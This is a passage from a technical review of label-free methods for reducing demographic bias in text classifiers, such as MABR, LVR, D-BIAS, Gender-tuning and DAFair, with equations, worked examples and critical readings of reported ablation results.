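| Right | 90% | 1 | 0.01 | Biased |
| Right | 50% | 1 | 0.25 | Not biased |
| Wrong | 90% | 5 | 0.81 | Biased |
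| Wrong | 10% | 5 | 0.01 | Biased |

JTT has no detector, so it treats all of the first model's errors alike. BLIND gives almost no weight to an error that its detector predicted, but keeps most of the weight of other errors. This could protect BLIND from wrong labels if the detector could predict the errors they cause, but those errors are probably among the hardest to predict. MABR changes what can be predicted from the embeddings instead of changing the weights of examples.

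### Which parts of MABR matter

Yin and colleagues tested MABR on Twitter sentiment and BIOS, then removed or replaced parts of the method. They used BERT and a second encoder, which they call DeBERTa in the set-up and RoBERTa in the results. The table shows the TPR gaps.

| Version | Sentiment, BERT | Sentiment, second encoder | BIOS, BERT | BIOS, second encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.243 | 0.261 | 0.135 | 0.132 |
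| Full MABR | 0.137 | 0.126 | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| Without detection at multiple layers | 0.145 | 0.162 | 0.128 | 0.121 |
| Without errors as hard examples | 0.139 | 0.142 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| JTT's way of finding bias, with gradient reversal | 0.173 | 0.169 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| MABR's way of finding bias, with JTT's upweighting | 0.168 | 0.160 | 0.131 | 0.137 |

The full method had the smallest gap in every column, and accuracy fell by less than two points. Using several layers mattered most on BIOS with BERT, where removing the extra layers lost about 80% of the improvement, compared with about 8% on sentiment with BERT. Leaving out the errors made less difference than leaving out the extra layers in all four columns.

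The last row is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind BLIND. If that version upweights everything MABR flags, it gives extra weight to the easy examples that BLIND downweights. Yet it reduced the sentiment gap for BERT to 0.168, compared with 0.202 for BLIND in the same experiments. The extra weight on errors may explain the smaller gap, in which case the reduction in bias may not come from identifying easy examples.

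Yin and colleagues didn't report results with random flags, which would show whether it matters which examples MABR hides. They also didn't report how the flags were distributed between men and women or between dialects, or whether a probe could still recover gender or dialect. The smaller gaps show that something in the procedure helps, but it could help without the flags identifying social bias.

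On BIOS, the paper's sufficiency scores with BERT for ordinary fine-tuning, INLP, RLACE, JTT and BLIND match those of Orgad and Belinkov to three decimal places. Five separate experiments would be very unlikely to match this closely by chance, so at least some of the scores may come from the earlier paper. If they do, MABR and these methods were not trained under the same conditions.

### What happens at each layer

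Every detector on BERT was more than 79% accurate before adversarial training on sentiment and more than 76% accurate afterwards. Yin and colleagues take the high initial accuracy as evidence that the classifier relies on shortcuts, and the fall as evidence that training removed some of them. But the classifier was about 77% accurate, so a detector that always predicted success would probably have scored nearly as well. It is hard to tell how much the detectors had learned without knowing their accuracy on the classifier's successes and errors separately.

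The lower layers changed least. Their detectors lost little accuracy, and their discriminators could still easily distinguish flagged examples from unflagged ones. The researchers suggest that these layers contain basic features of language that the encoder can't hide without performing worse on the task.

They then removed the detectors and discriminators from one block of layers at a time. With BERT, the TPR gap rose from 0.137 to 0.140 when layers 1 to 5 were left out, and to 0.142 when either higher block was. These differences are too small to rank the layers, since the gap for an ordinary BERT varied by about 0.02 between runs in Orgad and Belinkov's experiments. The effect was larger with the second encoder, where the gap rose from 0.126 to between 0.148 and 0.158. Removing layers 1 to 5 increased the gap about as much as removing either higher block, so the lower layers seem to contribute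 even though the encoder never learned to hide the flags there.

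## Can making each class's embeddings more alike remove unnamed attributes?

JTT, BLIND and MABR all try to pick out the training examples that involve a shortcut. Masoudian and colleagues' low variance regularization (LVR) instead pulls the embeddings of each class towards a common centre, so that all nurses end up with similar embeddings, and so do all surgeons. If the nurses' embeddings are nearly identical, they can't be used to tell which nurses are women or which are over 50. LVR therefore doesn't require anyone to label those attributes or even think of them.

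### One update, step by step

For each class $i$ in a batch, LVR averages the $m$ embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_m$ that belong to the class, then mixes in the centre from the previous batch:

$$C_i^{b} = (1-\omega)\,\frac{z_1 + \dots + z_m}{m} + \omega\, C_i^{b-1}.$$

The number $\omega$ sets the weight of the previous centre. The researchers used 0.3, so the current batch supplies 70% of the centre, the batch before it 21%, and the one before that about 6%. Including earlier batches steadies the centre when a batch contains only a few members of a class, or some unusual ones.

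The regularization loss adds up the distances between the embeddings and their centres:

$$L_r = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{r=1}^{m} \left\lVert z^{i}_r - C_i^{b} \right\rVert,$$

where $k$ is the number of classes and $z^i_r$ is the $r$-th embedding in class $i$. LVR also passes each centre through the classification layer, as if it were the embedding of a real text, and computes a loss $L_c$ for classifying it. With the ordinary task loss $L_t$, the total is

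$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = L_t + \lambda L_r + L_c.$$

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and a batch contains two nurses with embeddings (3, 0) and (1, 0). The nurses' centre from the previous batch was (1, 1).

1. The average of the two embeddings is (2, 0).
2. The new centre is 0.7 × (2, 0) + 0.3 × (1, 1) = (1.7, 0.3).
3. The embedding at (3, 0) differs from the centre by (1.3, −0.3), so its loss is $\sqrt{1.3^2 + 0.3^2}$, or about 1.33. The other nurse's loss is about 0.76.
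4. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two nurses together add about 0.21 to the total loss.
5. The classification layer receives the point (1.7, 0.3) with the label "nurse". If it gives "nurse" a probability of 70%, $L_c$ rises by about 0.36.
6. Training adjusts the adapter and the classification layer to lower the total. The encoder's own weights stay fixed.

The method's name refers to variance, but its loss adds up unsquared distances to the class centre. If we treat the centre as fixed, the loss therefore pulls every embedding towards it with the same strength, however far away the embedding is. With squared distances, the pull would grow in proportion to distance. Using unsquared distances limits the influence of mislabelled texts, but it also means that a female surgeon's embedding gets no extra pull if it lies far from those of other surgeons.

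If a class has no examples in a batch, LVR ignores it. If it has only one, that example is the centre, so its distance is zero and LVR doesn't pull on its embedding. This matters for small classes such as rappers, who account for only about one in 280 biographies in BIOS. If batches held 64 biographies, a rapper's biography would share a batch with another rapper's about one time in five, and LVR wouldn't pull on its embedding the rest of the time. A professor's biography would almost always share a batch with another professor's.

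### The same idea in face recognition

LVR closely resembles centre loss, which Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, introduced for a different purpose. A face recognition system has to compare people who were not in its training data, so it needs embeddings in which photographs of the same person lie close together. Wen and colleagues added this term to the usual classification loss:

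$$L_C = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i} \lVert x_i - c_{y_i} \rVert^2.$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of a photograph and $c_{y_i}$ is the centre for the person in it. Accuracy rose from 97.37% to 99.28% on a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person.

Wen and colleagues also keep part of each centre's previous value, so that a few mislabelled photographs don't move it too far, but their formula is slightly different. With the two nurses above and the setting they used in most experiments, the centre would move a third of the way from (1, 1) to the new average, compared with 70% of the way in LVR. Centre loss also keeps the stored centre when a class has only one example in the batch, so that example is still pulled towards it.

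Wen and colleagues warn that centre loss can't work alone, because the easiest way to make distances small is to turn every embedding into zeros. Only the classification loss prevents this. In LVR, $L_t$ provides the same protection, and $L_c$ adds to it by requiring the centres themselves to be recognisable.

In face recognition, each class is one person, and centre loss removes differences in pose or lighting between photographs of that person. It doesn't remove information about the person's gender, because gender is normally the same in every photograph. Even if every class shrank to a single point, a probe could learn which points belong to women.

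### Why it might remove attributes nobody named

Masoudian and colleagues argue that a protected attribute shifts some of a class's embeddings away from the others, and that reducing the spread of the class reduces this shift, whatever caused it. Suppose one number in the embedding separates nurses from surgeons, and another is higher for older writers. The second number doesn't help reduce the task loss, but differences in it among nurses increase the distance loss. Training can therefore lower the total loss by making the second number the same for all nurses, without any information about what it represents.

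The argument also applies to attributes that help with the task. If words associated with women move a biography's embedding towards "nurse", female surgeons' embeddings will be closer to the nurses' than male surgeons' are. The task loss may still be low, but the distance loss penalises each female surgeon's embedding for being far from the surgeons' centre, so it discourages this shortcut.

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, prove a result that supports this reasoning. For a single class, let $A$ be the average distance between embeddings from different groups, such as female and male surgeons. If there are more than two groups, $A$ is the largest such average. Then, with probability $1-\delta$,

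$$L_{\mathrm{worst}} - L_{\mathrm{avg}} \;\leq\; B\,C_1 A + C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(g/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left-hand side is how much worse the classifier does on the worst-served group than on the class as a whole. $B$ limits the size of the classification layer's weights, $C_1$ limits how fast the loss can change, and $C_2$ is the largest possible loss. The class has $g$ groups, and the smallest has $n$ training examples. If $A$ is small and no group is tiny, the classifier can't do much worse on any group than on the class as a whole.

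LVR limits $A$, because the distance between two embeddings can't exceed the sum of their distances from the centre, but the limit is looser when one group is small. Suppose all male surgeons have one embedding and all female surgeons have another, 2 units away. If half the surgeons are women, the centre is halfway between the two embeddings and the average distance from it is 1. If 14.6% are women, as in BIOS, the centre is 0.29 from the men and 1.71 from the women, and the average distance is only 0.5. LVR's loss is therefore half as large in the second case, even though the groups are equally far apart.

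The last term of the bound is also large for small groups. With two groups, $\delta = 0.05$ and 200 women in the class, it allows a difference of 38% of the largest possible loss even if $A$ is zero.

Correct-N-Contrast, the method that Zhang and colleagues built on this theorem, is more selective than LVR. It first trains an ordinary model, then pulls together examples of the same class that this model classified differently. It also pushes apart examples of different classes that the model classified the same way. On the celebrity photographs also used to test JTT, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 81.1% for the best earlier label-free method. Other ways of choosing the pairs worked less well, which suggests that pulling a whole class together may be less effective.

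Another weakness follows from the role of $B$. The encoder could halve all the distances between embeddings, both within and between classes, while the classification layer doubled its weights to compensate. The predictions would stay the same and $L_r$ would fall by half, but the embeddings would contain as much information about gender as before. A probe trained for a fixed number of steps might learn the smaller differences more slowly, so leakage could appear to fall. BERT's built-in normalisation limits how far its embeddings can shrink but doesn't stop them from moving closer together. Dividing the spread within classes by the spread between them would check for this, but Masoudian and colleagues don't report that ratio.

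### What the class itself reveals

Even if LVR worked perfectly and gave everyone in a class the same embedding, that embedding would still have to identify the class. In a dataset of 1,000 nurses, 80% of them women, and 1,000 surgeons, 20% of them women, a probe could predict "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon. It would be right about 800 of the 1,000 women and 800 of the 1,000 men, a balanced accuracy of 80%, even though the embeddings encode only occupation.

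For two groups, the best balanced accuracy that a probe can reach from the class alone is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{c} \left| P(c \mid \text{woman}) - P(c \mid \text{man}) \right|,$$

where $P(c \mid \text{woman})$ is the share of women who belong to class $c$. In the example the two differences are 0.6 each, which gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The result is 50% only if men and women are spread over the classes in the same proportions.

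Leakage after LVR should therefore be compared with this figure, rather than with chance, as Masoudian and colleagues do. With BERT on BIOS, LVR reduced gender leakage from 67.0% to 59.2%. Since many occupations in BIOS are dominated by one gender, much of the remaining leakage may come from the occupation itself, and no method could remove that without making the classifier worse.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a general version of this limit. When a class is more common in one group than in the other, features that hide the group both overall and within each class carry no information about the class. The proof rests on an identity that applies to the average embeddings in this example:

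$$D = p_w D_{\mathrm{nurse}} + (1-p_w)\, D_{\mathrm{surgeon}} + (p_w - p_m)\, S.$$

$D$ is the difference between the average embeddings of women and men, and $D_{\mathrm{nurse}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{surgeon}}$ are the same difference within each occupation. The shares of women and men who are nurses are $p_w$ and $p_m$, and $S$ is the difference between the average embeddings of male nurses and male surgeons. LVR shrinks the first two terms. The third is $0.6\,S$, which is zero only if male nurses and male surgeons have the same average embedding. Matsui Smola and Smola apply the identity to whole distributions, not only to averages, so neither a more flexible probe nor a better encoder can avoid this constraint.

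If the embeddings hid gender completely, the classifier would have to label the same share of women and men as nurses, although the true shares here are 80% and 20%. If it labelled half of each group as nurses, it would be wrong about at least 30% of the women and 30% of the men. Any other share would raise the minimum error for one group. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) states the general rule that at least one group's error rate will be no less than half the difference in base rates. According to *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019), the minimum combined error also rises as the embeddings hide the group better.

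### Collapse in training and on new texts

Embeddings within each class sometimes become more alike during training without any added loss. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They kept training networks that already made no errors on the training data, and found that each class's embeddings converged on their average until the differences between them were negligible. LVR pushes a model towards this state directly. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently doesn't reach it for new tweets, since dialect is still easy to recover from their embeddings.

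*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports that collapse often occurs on the training data but not on new data. In one experiment, an image classifier's classes shrank almost to points on the training images but stayed spread out on the test images. LVR's loss applies only to training texts. The probes found less leakage on other texts too, so the loss has some effect there, but this doesn't mean that the classes have collapsed.

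Hui and colleagues distinguish two ways new examples could collapse. In strong collapse, each lands on the centre of its correct class. They consider this impossible in practice, because it would require even a network trained on ten examples to classify everything as well as possible. In weak collapse, each new example lands on some class centre, possibly the wrong one.

Strong collapse would give men and women equal error rates, but weak collapse need not. Suppose a classifier puts every biography exactly on the nurses' centre or the surgeons' centre, but its mistakes follow stereotypes. It puts 30% of female surgeons and male nurses on the wrong centre, compared with 10% of male surgeons and female nurses. It then classifies 70% of female surgeons and 90% of male surgeons correctly, a TPR gap of 20 points, even though the embeddings at each centre are identical.

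Measuring leakage would not reveal the problem. With the same 1,000 nurses and 1,000 surgeons, 780 of the 1,000 women land on the nurses' centre and 780 of the 1,000 men on the surgeons' centre, so the best probe predicts gender with 78% accuracy. If the classifier made no mistakes, it would have no TPR gap, but the probe's accuracy would be higher, at 80%. Masoudian and colleagues measured only leakage and accuracy, so their results don't show whether LVR made error rates more equal.

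Collapse can also make embeddings less useful for other tasks. Hui and colleagues found cases in which networks with more collapse on their training data did worse when their embeddings were reused for other tasks. LVR treats the difference between a children's nurse and an emergency nurse the same way it treats the difference between a woman and a man. The loss of such distinctions matters less when each task has its own adapter, because developers can remove the adapter and still have the original encoder.

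### Is collapse a sign of fairness?

In *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for neural collapse in three versions of BERT that other researchers had debiased for gender. BERT learns by predicting words, so they treated each word in the vocabulary as a class and measured how tightly the embeddings for gendered words cluster.

Their results give little support to LVR's central idea. Compared with ordinary BERT, the spread within classes relative to the distance between them was smaller in one debiased model and larger in the other two. All three improved on a different measure of collapse, which is how consistently the average embedding for each word lines up with the weights the model uses to predict that word. Xu and colleagues suggest that the other measures are unstable because real language breaks the conditions for neural collapse, such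 as classes of equal size, which BIOS also lacks, and a training loss close to zero.

They then turned the alignment measure into a loss and added it to the three debiasing methods. On BIOS, the root-mean-square TPR gap fell from 0.132 to 0.126 with one method and from 0.127 to 0.126 with another, but rose from 0.124 to 0.128 with the third. Their loss needs a list of 425 gendered words, so unlike LVR, it can't target unnamed attributes.

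### Which parts of LVR matter

Masoudian and colleagues trained BERT with and without the memory and the centre-classification loss $L_c$. The first row of the table shows an ordinary adapter, and all the other versions include the distance loss. All figures are percentages.

| Version | BIOS: accuracy | BIOS: gender leakage | FDCL18: accuracy | FDCL18: dialect leakage | PAN16: accuracy | PAN16: gender leakage | PAN16: age leakage |
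|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 84.3 | 67.0 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 70.7 | 42.4 |
| Distance loss only | 80.2 | 60.9 | 81.1 | 72.8 | 91.2 | 54.4 | 24.3 |
| With memory | 83.5 | 59.6 | 81.1 | 72.0 | 91.1 | 54.4 | 22.3 |
| With $L_c$ | 83.8 | 59.8 | 81.5 | 70.9 | 91.4 | 55.5 | 23.1 |
| Full LVR | 84.0 | 59.2 | 81.7 | 66.7 | 91.3 | 54.4 | 21.9 |

Without LVR's other two parts, the distance loss achieves more than three-quarters of the full method's reduction in leakage on BIOS and FDCL18, nearly 90% for age on PAN16, and all of it for gender on PAN16. The full method's reduction brought leakage close to or below that of the label-dependent methods in the same experiments.

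Removing the memory increases leakage by 4.2 points on FDCL18 and by 0.6 to 1.2 points on the other datasets. The paper's description of the increase as considerable fits only FDCL18.

They also write that accuracy clearly degrades without $L_c$. When the memory is kept, removing $L_c$ lowers accuracy by 0.5 points on BIOS, 0.6 on FDCL18 and 0.2 on PAN16. Accuracy falls by a large amount only on BIOS when both parts are removed, and either part alone recovers most of it. The stated purpose of $L_c$ is to protect accuracy, but on FDCL18, adding it to the version with memory lowers leakage by 5.3 points and raises accuracy by only 0.6.

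BIOS may need the extra parts more because its 28 classes vary greatly in size. When a batch contains only two dietitians, their average is a poor estimate of where dietitians should be, and the memory makes it steadier. $L_c$ may also help by giving small occupations more influence on training. The task loss counts every biography equally, so professors dominate it, whereas $L_c$ counts every centre equally. In a batch with 19 professors and one rapper, the rapper's centre therefore counts as much as the professors' centre. On PAN16, which has only two classes, the two parts make almost no difference to accuracy.

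### Later tests of LVR

In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use people's descriptions of themselves as their signal instead of the spread within classes. The most direct later test of LVR is on speech. Lin and colleagues, who also tested BLIND on emotion recognition, adapted LVR to recordings in which listeners could hear several emotions at once. They skewed the training data so that each emotion had about 20 recordings from one gender for every one from the other. Unlike Masoudian and colleagues, they measured differences in error rates.

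| Speech encoder | Recordings | TPR gap, ordinary training | TPR gap, LVR | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, LVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | Podcasts | 0.19 | 0.18 | 72% | 72% |
| WavLM | Actors | 0.28 | 0.21 | 82% | 81% |
| XLSR | Podcasts | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 66% |
| XLSR | Actors | 0.25 | 0.17 | 83% | 81% |

LVR clearly narrowed the gap for the actors with both encoders. For the podcasts, it made little difference with WavLM and widened the gap with XLSR, where its gap was the largest of the five label-free methods. Gaps in false positive rates moved in the same directions. Lin and colleagues still conclude that LVR offers one of the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy among label-free methods. Giving more weight to the underrepresented gender left smaller gaps than LVR in all four cases, but it requires gender labels.

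Their version of LVR differs from the original in ways that could affect these results. It uses squared distances and puts no adapters inside the frozen speech encoder. Its formula for an emotion's centre also divides by the number of recordings in the batch, rather than the number that express that emotion. If an emotion makes up 10% of the labels, its centre settles at a tenth of its average embedding. If their code follows the printed formula, it pulls recordings of rare emotions towards zero rather than towards each other.

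## Can descriptions of social groups replace labelled examples?

LVR works without any information about which attributes matter, but developers often know which ones do, even when none of their training examples has a protected-attribute label. They may know, for instance, that a recruitment tool should ignore gender, or that a moderation tool shouldn't flag a comment for containing the word "gay". Several label-free methods take this knowledge as a word list or a few sentences about each group. Writing these takes far less work than labelling 400,000 biographies, but someone has to think of each attribute in advance and find words for it.

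### Scrubbing identity words

Scrubbing deletes words in the training text that state the protected attribute. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed names and pronouns from biographies, but the remaining words still indicated gender.

Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, tested scrubbing with BERT on BIOS and on Wikipedia comments that people had rated toxic or harmless. They replaced identity words with BERT's mask token. On BIOS, this cut the TPR gap from 0.145 to 0.103 with almost no loss of accuracy. Scrubbing did not help on the comments. Before scrubbing, BERT flagged every artificial test comment containing "gay" or "homosexual" as toxic. Its average false positive rate over 50 group words was 7.3% before scrubbing and 7.7% after.

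The researchers suspect that pretraining makes scrubbing less effective. During pretraining, BERT predicts hidden words from the words around them, so it learns to link "gay" with words that often appear nearby. Scrubbing hides "gay" during fine-tuning but leaves those words in place. The classifier learns that they indicate toxicity and may extend this to "gay" when the word appears in a new comment. A model that starts with random weights has no such links, which fits Steed and colleagues' finding that removing comments with group words worked only without pretraining.

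### Masking the proxies as well

Panda and colleagues therefore designed D-BIAS, which also masks the words most closely associated with the identity words. It has three steps:

1. Count how often each word in the training data appears together with each identity word.
2. Mask the identity words, and any word whose association with one of them exceeds a threshold.
3. Fine-tune BERT on the masked text in the usual way.

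The association score is normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{nPMI}(w,a) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(w,a)}{p(w)\,p(a)}}{-\log p(w,a)},$$

where $p(w)$ and $p(a)$ are the shares of texts that contain the word $w$ and the identity word $a$, and $p(w,a)$ is the share that contain both. The score is 1 if the two words always appear together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never meet.

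Suppose half of 1,000 biographies use "she". The word "husband" appears in 40 biographies, 36 of which use "she", so its score is $\log(0.036/0.02)$ divided by $-\log 0.036$, or about 0.18. The word "hospital" appears in 100 biographies, 55 of which use "she", and scores about 0.03. With a threshold of 0.1, D-BIAS would mask "husband" and keep "hospital".

| Words masked in training | BIOS: accuracy | BIOS: TPR gap | Artificial comments: average false alarm rate | Real comments: average false alarm rate |
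|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 0.145 | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| Identity words | 85.9% | 0.103 | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Random 30% of words | 85.4% | 0.110 | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| Identity words and proxies (D-BIAS) | 84.4% | 0.088 | 1.8% | 1.7% |

On the comments, the benefit depends on which words D-BIAS masks, because masking random words didn't help. The improvement for "gay" is large but uncertain, since the paper gives the word's false alarm rate on the artificial comments as 18% in one place and 38% in another.

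The BIOS results are harder to interpret. Masking random words narrowed the gap almost as much as scrubbing did. According to the paper, the experiments used biographies with names and pronouns already removed, so scrubbing should have had nothing to remove. Perhaps only the ordinary BERT saw the pronouns, in which case scrubbing would account for about three-quarters of D-BIAS's improvement and masking proxies for the rest. Masking proxies did narrow some of the largest occupational gaps, from about 36 points to 12 for people working as models and from about 21 to 9.5 for pastors.

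Proxies can also be legitimate evidence. In BIOS, "software" and "computers" appear more often in men's biographies, but they also help identify software engineers. The words most associated with "gay" in the Wikipedia comments include slurs, which are good evidence that a comment is toxic. On real comments that mention the groups, D-BIAS halved the false alarm rate, but average accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.8%, so the classifier probably missed more toxic comments.

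### Gender-tuning

Gender-tuning replaces gendered words with other words instead of leaving them masked. Ghanbarzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Gender-tuning*, use a list of masculine and feminine words and do the following during fine-tuning:

1. Mask each gendered word in a training text.
2. Have the language model predict a word for each gap. "He is a powerful actor" might become "She is a powerful actress".
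3. Classify the new text, using the original text's label as the right answer.
4. Update the model on a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L_{\mathrm{joint}} = \alpha L_{\mathrm{perturb}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\mathrm{fine\text{-}tuning}}.$$

$L_{\mathrm{perturb}}$ is the loss for predicting the masked words, and $L_{\mathrm{fine\text{-}tuning}}$ is the loss for classifying the text. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.7. If the model gives the original word "he" a probability of 60% and the right class a probability of 90%, the joint loss is about 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 0.11 = 0.39, and over 90% of it comes from predicting the pronoun.

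This is odd for a debiasing method, because the prediction loss is lowest when the model restores the original gendered word. In a sample of 300 texts, the model predicted a neutral word 46% of the time, the original word 29% of the time and a word of the opposite gender 17% of the time. Still, the prediction loss seems to help, since BERT had stronger gender associations on all three tasks when trained on the classification loss alone.

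The researchers measured how strongly the embeddings link men with careers, mathematics and science, and women with family and the arts. A score of zero means no association. As a control, they masked a random 5% of each text.

| Task | Encoder | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random masking | Gender-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | 0.291 | 0.331 | 0.176 |
| Grammatical acceptability | BERT | 0.181 | 0.343 | 0.096 |
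| Matching questions to answers | BERT | 0.365 | 0.178 | 0.091 |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 0.630 | 0.605 | 0.461 |
| Grammatical acceptability | RoBERTa | 0.210 | 0.201 | 0.166 |
| Matching questions to answers | RoBERTa | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.230 |

Gender-tuning had the lowest score in every row and slightly improved accuracy. Random masking also lowered four of the six scores, and for BERT on questions and answers, its reduction was about two-thirds as large as Gender-tuning's. None of these tasks shows whether the classifier treats men and women differently, so we don't know how Gender-tuning would affect a TPR gap.

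### Where word lists stop working

Word lists work well for gender because English marks it with many words. BIOS is an especially easy case because its gender labels come from the pronouns in the biographies. When D-BIAS counts which words appear alongside "she", it is in effect using those labels.

Methods that rely on identity words don't work when the attribute shows only in writing style. D-BIAS needs an identity word to calculate which other words are proxies for age. Gender-tuning would have nothing to mask, so it would reduce to ordinary fine-tuning. A developer could mask a long list of dialect spellings instead, but that would remove much of a tweet's content.

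Lists of identity words also protect only the people a text mentions. D-BIAS can make a classifier less likely to flag comments about gay people, but it cannot directly identify comments written by gay people.

### Comparing each text with a pair of sentences

DAFair, Iskander and colleagues' method, describes each group in whole sentences. In one pair, the first sentence is "This is a biography about a male", and the second has "female" in place of "male". If a training text's embedding is closer to one sentence than the other, DAFair adds a penalty to the loss.

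For each training text, with embedding $e$, the method works like this:

1. Compute the embeddings $a_j$ and $b_j$ of the two sentences in pair $j$.
2. Take the dot products $e \cdot a_j$ and $e \cdot b_j$ as measures of similarity.
3. Apply the softmax function to turn the two similarities into shares $d_j$ that add up to one.
4. Measure how far the shares are from 50–50 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and add up the results over $K$ pairs.

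The total loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{K} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(d_j \,\middle\|\, \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right)\right).$$

Suppose a nurse's biography has a dot product of 2 with the sentence about a woman and 1 with the sentence about a man. The shares are $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 0.73$ and 0.27, where $e$ here is the constant 2.718. The penalty is

$$0.73 \log\frac{0.73}{0.5} + 0.27 \log\frac{0.27}{0.5} \approx 0.11.$$

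If both dot products were 2, the penalty would be zero. The penalty depends only on the difference between them, so 12 and 11 would give the same penalty as 2 and 1.

If the two dot products are equal, the text's embedding is perpendicular to the difference between the two sentence embeddings. DAFair therefore has much the same aim as the projection methods, which remove a direction that separates the groups. But it gets the direction from a pair of sentences instead of labelled examples, and trains the encoder to avoid using that direction instead of editing the embeddings afterwards.

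The penalty has an upper limit of about 0.69, so it hardly changes once the difference between the dot products is large. The pull towards equality is strongest at a difference of about 1.5 and roughly 500 times weaker at a difference of 10. Dot products between vectors of 768 numbers can differ by that much, so the most strongly gendered biographies may get the least correction.

Training can also reduce the penalty without debiasing the biographies' embeddings. Iskander and colleagues recompute the sentence embeddings every 200 batches as the encoder changes. If the encoder learned to ignore the words "male" and "female", the two sentences would have nearly the same embedding, and every biography would be about equally similar to both. The encoder could still use "husband" or "women's college" to predict an occupation. Training a probe on the embeddings would show whether this happens,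 but the researchers measured only predictions.

### Does DAFair reduce bias?

The researchers asked ChatGPT to write ten pairs of sentences for each task, and picked four at random for each training step. They increased $\lambda$ gradually so that early training focused on the task. They compared DAFair with JTT, which gives more weight to examples that a first model gets wrong, and BLIND, which gives less weight to examples where it is easy to predict whether the main model will be right. The figures are averages over five runs.

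| Encoder | Method | BIOS: accuracy | BIOS: TPR gap | Sentiment: accuracy | Sentiment: TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.4% | 14.7 | 79.2% | 25.3 |
| BERT | JTT | 81.3% | 14.2 | 78.1% | 23.7 |
| BERT | BLIND | 82.5% | 13.8 | 76.5% | 22.7 |
| BERT | DAFair | 82.3% | 12.3 | 77.2% | 21.7 |
| DeBERTa | Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.4% | 14.6 | 78.4% | 29.6 |
| DeBERTa | JTT | 82.0% | 14.3 | 77.4% | 28.1 |
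| DeBERTa | BLIND | 82.4% | 13.9 | 77.2% | 27.3 |
| DeBERTa | DAFair | 82.2% | 12.9 | 77.9% | 26.2 |

DAFair had the smallest TPR gap in all four comparisons, but it removed only 11% to 16% of the original gap. Its lead over BLIND was clearest for BERT on BIOS, at 1.5 points. On sentiment, the lead was about one point, but BLIND's results varied by more than two points between runs.

BLIND did better than DAFair on the other three fairness measures for sentiment with BERT. It reduced the separation score, which compares predictions for people with the same true class, from 0.11 to 0.05, while DAFair reduced it to 0.09. On BIOS, DAFair had the better separation score, at 1.90 compared with 2.35 for BLIND and 2.59 for ordinary fine-tuning.

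A single pair of sentences gives most of the benefit:

| Number of pairs | BIOS: accuracy | BIOS: TPR gap | Sentiment: accuracy | Sentiment: TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 83.4% | 14.7 | 79.2% | 25.3 |
| 1 | 82.9% | 13.1 | 77.5% | 22.7 |
| 2 | 82.6% | 12.8 | 77.2% | 22.2 |
| 4 | 82.3% | 12.3 | 77.2% | 21.7 |
| 8 | 82.3% | 12.2 | 77.5% | 22.2 |

Accuracy fell by about one point on BIOS with four or eight pairs added, and by nearly two points on sentiment with any number of pairs, although the paper states that adding them doesn't affect accuracy.

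The sentiment result is surprising because the sentences describe the author in standard English, as in "A tweet written by a black speaker", and contain no African-American English. For the method to work as intended, the encoder has to embed that description similarly to tweets with spellings such as "talmbout". BERT may have learned such a connection from text about dialects, but the experiments don't show that it did. Testing DAFair with unrelated pairs, such as one sentence about a cat and one about a dog, would show whether the content of the sentences matters. Without that control, the smaller gap could be a side effect of adding any penalty of this form.

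DAFair still requires a description of every group. The researchers note that it can handle more than two groups, so a developer could write one sentence for each of the five age groups in PAN16. It is unclear whether an encoder would place tweets by 30-year-olds near a sentence about people aged 25 to 34.

### Using warmth and competence instead of groups

Another approach tries to avoid listing groups. According to the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology, people judge social groups mainly on warmth (whether a group seems friendly and trustworthy) and competence (whether it seems capable). If stereotypes about women, immigrants and older people all use these two dimensions, removing the dimensions from a language model might reduce bias against every group at once.

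Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model*, tried this on word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every sentence. For each dimension, they took 15 pairs of opposites, such as "sociable" and "unsociable". They then found the directions that separate the opposites and removed those directions from all the vectors. Their main test ranks professions by similarity to each of two groups and measures how well the two rankings agree, with a score of 1 meaning they are identical.

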